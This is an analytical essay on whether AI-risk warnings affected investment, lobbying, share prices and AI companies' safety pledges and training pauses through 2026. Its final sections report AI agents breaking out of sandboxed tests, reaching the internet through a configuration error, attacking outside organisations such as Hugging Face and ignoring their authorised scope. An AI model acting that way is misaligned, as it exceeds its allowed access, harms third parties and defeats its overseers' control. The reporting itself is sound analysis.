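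Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 added pressure, because investors who dislike a delay can now sell their shares at any moment. Selling does not remove directors, but if the share price falls, raising money becomes more expensive and employees, whose support decided the outcome at OpenAI, lose wealth. Listing also makes it easier for investors to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who claim that a public benefit corporation has failed to balance its duties normally need to own 2% of the shares between them, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. They could sue directors for neglecting safety or profit, though courts give directors wide discretion in both cases.

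The company's bills may matter more than its legal form, because its existing commitments fall due whether or not it has a new model to sell. The money from the share sale would cover those commitments for about a year, so the trust's directors could afford one long delay. After that, they would need revenue to keep growing or investors to keep providing money.

### How does the industry influence the law?

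If companies cannot restrain themselves, a law could bind all of them at once. But the same companies spend money to influence the law, and they can afford to spend a great deal. Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. At the rate planned for 2026, the four hyperscalers would spend that much on data centres, chips and other assets in about an hour and a half.

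Spending on lobbying has continued to rise. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government called a record at the end of that year. The two counts must differ in what they include, so they are better evidence of the direction of spending than of its exact level. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose nearly 70% in 2025, to nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

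The number of lobbyists working on AI has also grown, by 168% since 2022 according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), citing that count, reports that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025. Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation, and it counts anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once. Software and services companies account for only 30% of the total, and the rest work for hospitals, banks, media companies, manufacturers and others. A hospital's lobbyist may care about medical software and have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Some AI lobbying also supports safeguards. Anthropic, another of the big spenders, has backed several safety laws. The figures are good evidence that AI lobbying has grown, but they don't measure opposition to safeguards.

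Interviews give a better idea of what the industry does with its access. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts about how companies influence American AI policy and which methods matter most.

| Method | Interviews that mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
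| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that rules would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the only real experts |
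| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping coverage that officials then read |

Several of these methods work without dishonesty, as when officials drafting a law start from a company's own safety framework. One former congressional staffer compared debating AI companies on technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Other interviewees said politicians enjoyed being close to a famous chief executive.

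Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Their answers are more evidence that companies mainly want less regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, also notes that technology companies have rarely sought rules to protect themselves from competition. It warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies threatened by AI could try to sway a regulator too.

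The study is small and predates most of the recent laws. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies could not give their side. The number of experts who mentioned a method also does not show how often it succeeds. Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), take a much broader approach and identify 249 instances of 27 methods of capture in 100 news articles. But they too say they do not measure how much capture occurs, and articles chosen for a study of capture will contain a lot of it.

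There is some evidence against the common suspicion that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the staff to check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal AI rules and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This makes it unlikely that companies rely on public comments alone to control what officials know. It is weaker evidence about private meetings, which leave no such record.

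Opponents can use the argument about China to defeat almost any safeguard. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In the terms of the race model, such language increases enmity, which increases the risk each side is willing to take.

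Abiri, a law professor in Shenzhen, disputes three claims behind the argument. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. The third is that deregulation makes a country more secure. He thinks it makes a country less secure, because rivals and terrorists soon get the same dangerous abilities.

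His third reply is the strongest, since a virus made with an American model would be as dangerous to Americans as one made with a Chinese model. The first is weaker, because even a lead of a few months could matter if AI began to speed up its own development. Also, if abilities do spread that fast, rules in one country offer limited protection against models built in another. Whether the second holds depends on the rule. A duty to publish test results might well reassure investors, but a cap that made a planned data centre useless would not.

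### When does safety pay?

Caution sometimes benefits investors. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions or leaks data. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make models obedient and hard to hack, and some of that work also reduces catastrophic risk. Anthropic has a strong reputation for caution and has still grown very quickly, though the quality of its models for programming may explain much of that growth.

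Companies also have to fear the consequences of an accident. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The owners of an AI company might expect something similar after a serious incident, especially as governments could punish the whole industry. Even rivals therefore share an interest in preventing the first disaster. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging careful companies less.

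These incentives work best for failures that are visible, fairly frequent and small enough for the company to survive. Customers soon notice if an agent deletes their files, but they cannot tell whether a model would help a stranger make a virus, and they would gain little personally from paying extra for one that wouldn't. Similarly, fear of a shutdown gives a company reason to avoid a scandal next year, but no extra reason to avoid a catastrophe so large that no regulator is left to respond.

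Delay also harms people other than the developers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their inventions created, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. If AI produced new medicines and their value were divided the same way, most of it would go to patients, and companies would have too little reason to hurry. The externality argument therefore shows that developers give too little weight to catastrophe, but not that AI progress as a whole is too fast.

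According to Jones's summary of his earlier work on this trade-off, people might reasonably accept quite large risks from AI if it also reduced deaths from other causes. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of that work for non-economists, allows for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Including that growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people would still become richer if they waited.

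The disagreement is about whether a delay would reduce the chance of extinction enough to justify the deaths that earlier AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, a rough calculation is that delaying it by a year would lead to about six million additional deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than that if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If extra research would help as much as Amodei believes, the delay would easily be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.075% would reject the delay however well the research went, as would someone who takes the risk seriously but expects companies to waste the year.

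Even if markets reward safety too little, new laws might not help. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that since the printing press, legislators have repeatedly panicked over new technologies and written rules that protected established companies and soon went out of date. He would leave most problems to existing law on fraud, contracts and injury, which judges can adapt case by case. That may be sensible for most harms from AI, but judges mainly act after someone has been harmed, which is too late for a catastrophe.

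## Have warnings changed how much is invested?

If warnings about catastrophe could overcome the incentives to invest, they should affect how much AI companies spend, their share prices and how easily they raise money. This test of the advocates' influence is useful but imperfect, because most safeguards don't require companies to invest less. A developer could admit auditors, buy insurance and report every incident without cancelling any data centres.

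### Spending after the 2023 letters

The pause letter came out in March 2023 and the Statement on AI Risk in May. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $127 billion on capital projects in 2022 and about $113 billion in 2023, according to their annual reports. Most of the fall came from Amazon, which was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic, so it is not good evidence that the letters reduced investment. In 2024 the three companies' spending rose by 55%, to about $175 billion. With Microsoft, the total for that year was about $250 billion, by Fitzgerald's figures.

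Investors also kept funding AI developers despite the warnings. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the Statement on AI Risk four months earlier.

A rise in investment after a warning does not prove that the warning had no effect. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months before the pause letter, and companies were rushing to meet the new demand. No one can observe what they would have spent if the letters had not been published. Every large AI company heard the same warnings, so there is no comparison group either. If the letters had reduced spending in 2024 by 1%, the difference would have been $2.5 billion, far too little to notice in totals growing this fast.

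The letters are unlikely to have reduced investment by much, because spending would have had to grow by much more than 55% without them. They could even have increased it, since AI that might become powerful enough to threaten humanity might also become extremely valuable. Musk launched his own AI company in the same year that he signed the pause letter.

### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

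Share prices react faster than construction plans, so they offer a clearer test. On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk backed him over the weekend. Investors could first respond when markets opened on Monday.

The table's price moves for Nvidia and SoftBank come from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Those for the other chipmakers and the indexes come from The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The hyperscalers' figures are late-morning prices from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

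| Company or index | Change on 14 September | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close |
| AMD and Broadcom | Each down more than 4% | Close |
| Micron | Down more than 5% | Close |
| PHLX index of chip companies | −5.9% | Close |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Tokyo trading |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% | Late morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Late morning |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% | Late morning |
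| Amazon | Down about 1.6% | Late morning |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% | Close |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains. Communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes both, closed 2.79% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon are in other sectors, so we can't infer from that figure how they closed.

Chipmakers' shares fell while those of three of their biggest customers rose because the customers' spending is the chipmakers' revenue. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop adding data centres and collect the returns from the ones already built. Their profits could keep rising as their costs fell, while Nvidia would lose orders. Dan Ives, another analyst, pointed out that a company such as Meta could also use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic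 to catch up. Neither explanation accounts for the fall in Amazon's shares. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic and might lose business if Anthropic slowed down, but Google also sells computing power to Anthropic.

Other things were worrying investors that day:

- Oil rose to nearly $110 a barrel in the morning before settling at $105.68, up 1%, because of fighting in the Middle East.
- The interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and future profits less valuable.
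- Traders saw a chance of about 90% that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise its own rate two days later.
- Altman had said in an interview published that Saturday that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which delayed a possible windfall for SoftBank.

KC Rajkumar, an analyst at Lynx Equity Strategies, blamed interest rates and geopolitics for the chipmakers' fall, according to *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*. That explanation fits the day's market moves poorly. The ten-year rate rose only 0.02 points from Friday, to 4.98%, and investors already expected the Federal Reserve's decision. Higher rates would normally hurt software companies too, yet ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday gained between 4% and 7.4%. Investors had been selling software shares because they feared competition from AI, so a slowdown in AI was good news for those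 companies. Cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike rose 12–14%, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

The warnings therefore probably moved prices. But Amodei's essay, the support from Altman and Musk, and Altman's interview all came out within two days, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so nobody can separate their effects, least of all for SoftBank.

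### How much of Nvidia's fall was unusual?

Economists estimate the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They choose a date and look at earlier days to see how the share usually moves with the market. They then subtract the move they would have expected from the one that happened. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

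Here *α* is the share's average daily drift, which is close enough to zero to ignore over one day. *β* (beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market. A share with a beta of 2 typically falls by 2% when the market falls by 1%.

If Nvidia's beta is 2, a reasonable assumption for a volatile technology company, then the S&P 500's 0.48% fall implies a 0.96% fall in Nvidia. Nvidia fell by 3.4%, so its abnormal return was about −2.4%. The abnormal return would be −2.7% with a beta of 1.5 and −2.9% with a beta of 1, so it does not depend much on the assumed beta.

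If Nvidia's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2% (also an assumption), the 2.4% gap is only 1.2 standard deviations, and researchers usually look for about two before they rule out chance. The chip index is stronger evidence. Under the same two assumptions, its abnormal return was −4.9%, or about 2.5 standard deviations. Even that was not unprecedented. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that morning that the index was heading for its worst day since 1 July, only ten weeks earlier.

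Subtracting the market's move can also remove part of the effect, because Nvidia is large enough to help move the S&P 500. If it made up 8% of the index, its fall alone would account for 0.27 of the 0.48 percentage points that the index lost.

Investors may have taken the warning seriously even if the abnormal return was small. A fall of 2.4% would make sense if they saw a 10% chance of a slowdown that would cut Nvidia's value by about a quarter, or if they were certain of a very mild slowdown. One day's price isn't enough to tell which they expected.

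Studying many warnings together would give a more reliable answer, but there seems to be no scholarly event study of AI safety warnings or AI safety bills. One of the closest studies, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), applies the method to news about what AI agents can do, measuring returns from the day before each event to the day after. Around one event in February 2026, the companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened had the sharpest falls. The paper describes its results as exploratory.

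Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of danger. She then tested whether shares sensitive to each type of news earn higher returns, as they should if investors want compensation for a risk. Only the category labelled misinformation showed a reliable effect. Shares that tended to rise with that news earned about half a percentage point a month more than those that did not, after adjustment for standard market risks. News about malicious use showed no reliable effect, and the articles yielded no separate measure for AI safety failures, the category closest to loss of control.

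The misinformation label is misleading, because coverage peaked mainly around government policy, including the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that investors dislike uncertainty about AI policy and welcome news that resolves it. This somewhat supports Abiri's claim that clear rules can attract investment, though Shen reached this interpretation after seeing the results. Her data also end before the 2026 warnings.

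### Did the fall last?

Nvidia closed at $210.96 on 14 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, which implies a price of about $218 before the essay. *NVIDIA Aktie* (2026) reports a close of $213.90 two days later. By the morning of 29 September the stock was trading at about $230, more than 5% above its pre-essay price, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?*. AMD had risen by more than a fifth in the same two weeks.

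Share prices could have recovered even if investors were still worried about a slowdown, because Nvidia's board had just authorised the company to buy back another $150 billion of its own shares, which tends to support the price. But other news soon outweighed any lasting damage the warnings did to the value of chipmakers. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October.

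Much larger falls followed, for other reasons. By early November chip companies had lost about $3.7 trillion in market value since that record. Hindustan Times' *Chip stocks rebound as Nvidia, AMD and Intel gain* attributes the loss to concern about AI spending and the debts of smaller cloud companies. On 5 November, after Democrats won control of Congress, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5% and Nvidia by 9.3%. Several opponents of data centres had campaigned for the party, and investors feared delays to the centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026).

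At first sight, investors took this political threat far more seriously than Amodei's warning. An event study makes the comparison less clear.

| Date | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return if beta is 1 | If beta is 1.5 | If beta is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | −3.4% | −0.48% | −2.9% | −2.7% | −2.4% |
| 5 November | −9.3% | −4.36% | −4.9% | −2.8% | −0.6% |

If Nvidia is assumed to move twice as much as the market (a beta of 2), the market's own fall accounts for nearly all of Nvidia's fall in November. That result would be misleading if fear for AI investment caused the market's fall, but fair if investors were selling for unrelated reasons. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* mentions two such reasons, high valuations and profit-taking after a rally the day before. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) cautions that the coverage did not establish the election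 as the only cause.

### What the companies planned to spend

The hyperscalers' spending forecasts are better evidence of whether the warnings changed any plans than Nvidia's share price, which can fall without anyone cancelling an order for its chips. The companies update these forecasts when they report their results. These are the forecasts for 2026 that Fitzgerald collected, in billions of dollars.

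| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The midpoint of the total range fell by $2.5 billion, or about 0.3%, between July and October. The companies' explanations suggest that this was not the start of a slowdown, even though "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei's essay and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face all came within or close to those three months. Microsoft made the only cut, of $5 billion, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," she said (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Meta raised the bottom of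 its range by $5 billion.

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. That figure is weak evidence of the September warnings' effect, because the quarter ended about two weeks after the essay and the companies had ordered most of the equipment long before. Their plans for 2027 are better evidence. In late October Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" next year, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them unless "pacing" becomes serious.

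Rajkumar looked for slower chip deliveries and cancelled orders and found neither. He also noted that Amodei had not asked anyone to build less hardware. Since companies also need chips to run existing models, a slowdown in training might leave much of the spending in place. Timothy Arcuri of UBS did not expect a severe slowdown, but he called the warnings a significant new risk for chipmakers because investors had already priced their shares as if construction would go very well.

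Investors have put more visible pressure on capex than advocates have, and investors' concern is whether it will pay off. In July Alphabet announced the largest quarterly profit in its history and raised its spending forecast by $15 billion, and its shares fell more than 7%, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). In October the shares fell almost 13%, their worst day ever, after disappointing results, including weak growth in the company's search business. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion over the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier.

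Even this pressure has not yet reduced the companies' spending plans; Alphabet kept its higher forecast in October. But it could if the companies had to borrow much more, and the credit-rating agency Moody's warned in July that the spending could weaken their credit. A slowdown that began this way would reduce training compute without improving safety research, and companies short of money might cut safety work first.

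### Listings and new funding

OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 is the clearest case of a company linking a financial decision to safety. According to Mint's *US market crash*, Altman said the company needed to focus on safety. He also called it an "ill-advised moment" for a share sale, which could equally refer to the market or to the Hugging Face attack. In October OpenAI was still raising money privately, hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing and seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

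Anthropic went ahead with its public offering in November, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Amodei's essay came out between the two valuations.

Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value suggest that the essay was not what worried them. In early October, three weeks after it appeared, they thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the market fell on 5 November. Demand was then stronger than expected. Anthropic had planned to charge $70–78 a share but charged $83, and the shares ended their first day at $97.17.

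About $79 billion of the $81 billion raised in the offering went to the company. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion, out of the 980 million offered. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies the sellers as the seven founders. Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

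Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history even though it told investors that its product might endanger humanity. Without warnings about AI, it might have raised even more, or it might have raised less, since its reputation for caution may have attracted some buyers. Its revenue was growing so fast that either effect would be hard to detect.

### How much money goes to safety?

The table compares the former Center for AI Policy employee's rough guesses about donors' spending with $730 billion, the midpoint of the hyperscalers' October forecast.

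| Type of spending | Best guess per year | Range | Capex for each dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donor spending on AI safety | $800 million | $400 million to $2 billion | About $900 (range $365 to $1,800) |
| Political advocacy | $20 million | $4 million to $300 million | About $36,500 (range $2,400 to $182,500) |

My best guess is that the hyperscalers spend as much in ten hours as donors spend on AI safety in a year. Microsoft's $5 billion cut hardly changed the hyperscalers' total spending, but it was about six times what donors spend on AI safety annually.

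The comparison exaggerates the gap because capital spending also pays for ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. The donor figure is also a guess from 2025 and leaves out the AI companies' own safety research. But even if the companies spent ten times as much on safety as donors do, the hyperscalers would still spend about $80 on capital projects for every dollar spent on safety.

The ratio also does not show what the right amount would be. Advocates do not have to match the industry's spending to influence it. A law that delayed one large data centre could affect more money than all advocacy groups together spend in a decade.

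Anthropic's success could narrow the gap. Its founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, and thousands of current and former employees are likely to become millionaires. If the founders gave 1% of their holdings to AI safety each year, donor spending on it would nearly triple. Much of the movement's money would then depend on the value of Anthropic's shares, which might make donors reluctant to support groups that want to stop the company from building its next model.

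## Have AI companies slowed down or kept their safety promises?

Whether a company keeps its own promises is a better test of how careful it is than its spending. But the test is easy to pass, because companies choose what to promise and often how to word it.

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting them from theft and publishing their capabilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters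 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI passed 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score in this area was 17%. The paper also gives it as 22.9%, but that figure doesn't fit its scores for individual companies.

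Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since describing a company's defences publicly could help thieves. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. Every company passed the test on reporting its models' capabilities, but such reports also help advertise the models. Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments, and the White House had set up no system for checking compliance.

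At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies made a more demanding promise. They would publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, reports that two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had still not published a framework two years later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published theirs but then weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its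 place.

The experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four of the eight companies in the previous edition received a lower grade this time, and only Meta improved. None of the nine companies scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

These grades come from people with their own views on AI risk. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and the panel included Stuart Russell, David Krueger and the head of Encode. Companies earn credit on two of the 37 indicators for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence. The finding about weakened pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

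### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's retreat drew the most criticism because the company had been the first to publish a framework of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It would have to stop if a model became dangerous faster than the company could put safeguards in place.

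Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now has one list of what it will do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had once committed to security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, but that is now only on the second list.

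In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
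- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, the case advocates fear most. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in such a race, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But this did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest protections alone.

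Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's decision to drop its safety pledge by telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. Futurism called this justification spurious, arguing that Anthropic could have kept leading by example. It also found the timing suspicious because the Pentagon was threatening to end a $200 million contract. That suspicion seems weak, since the dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and gave up the contract.

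Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that only the company has to find reasonable. Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, are more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that since 2024 a footnote in the old pledge had allowed Anthropic an exception if competitors were less careful. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise Anthropic would not keep, and they welcome the company's new reports on overall risk, which also cover some models used only internally.

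But they agree that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding. They also see a loss, because a pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way that a report admitting unacceptable risk will not. They argue that if the lack of regulation was the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so, calling from June onwards for compulsory testing.

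Anthropic has kept some of the smaller promises that replaced the pledge. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own filters on biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported success in October, though the company both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

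### What stopped in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend that version too. Starting in July, the two leading developers also interrupted their own training and research.

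| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What continued or came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Research use of frontier models on tasks that could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI reviewed tasks one by one before allowing them again |
| August, for two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
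| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | The pause did not cover lower-risk training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Both resumed, without internet access |
| Reported on 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 |
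| From 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its latest model, for at least six weeks | Training could start on 11 January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning in August to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Agents also practise using tools at this stage, so it carries much of the risk of a break-out. The company said these changes had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. In a September post called "Path to Astra", OpenAI wrote that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

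Anthropic described its own summer pause in a 31 August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts". Its Claude models had also broken out of supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of outside organisations.

OpenAI's September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training after an 11-day pause. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders might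 have assumed that training was still on hold.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Press accounts differ about what Anthropic stopped in November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company was delaying training while it improved security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it was pausing the general release of new models. The difference matters because a company that only withholds a release can keep training the model and using it internally.

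Even if the six-week delay is a true training delay, it is about a quarter as long as the pause that the 2023 letter requested from every lab at once. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days.

### Why did they stop?

Amodei's essay of 12 September came after the pauses of July and August, so it cannot have caused them. OpenAI said it stopped in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest danger level on the company's own cybersecurity scale. OpenAI would have had to deal with both security problems even if no advocate had written to it. A company whose agents have broken into another firm also has reason to fear lawsuits and new laws.

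Staff pressure may have contributed to the August pause, which OpenAI announced three weeks after employees published "Pacing the Frontier". But the employees asked for ways to slow the whole industry, not for one company to stop, and the attack is enough to explain the pause.

The September pause is harder to interpret because it began eight days after the essay, which Altman had supported, and on the day of an incident. If the essay had any effect, it may have been on how much OpenAI stopped. In August OpenAI had exempted smaller training runs, whereas in September it halted both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of those models. The broader pause could equally have been a response to a second failure in three months. OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that ignores its limits is both dangerous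 and hard to sell.

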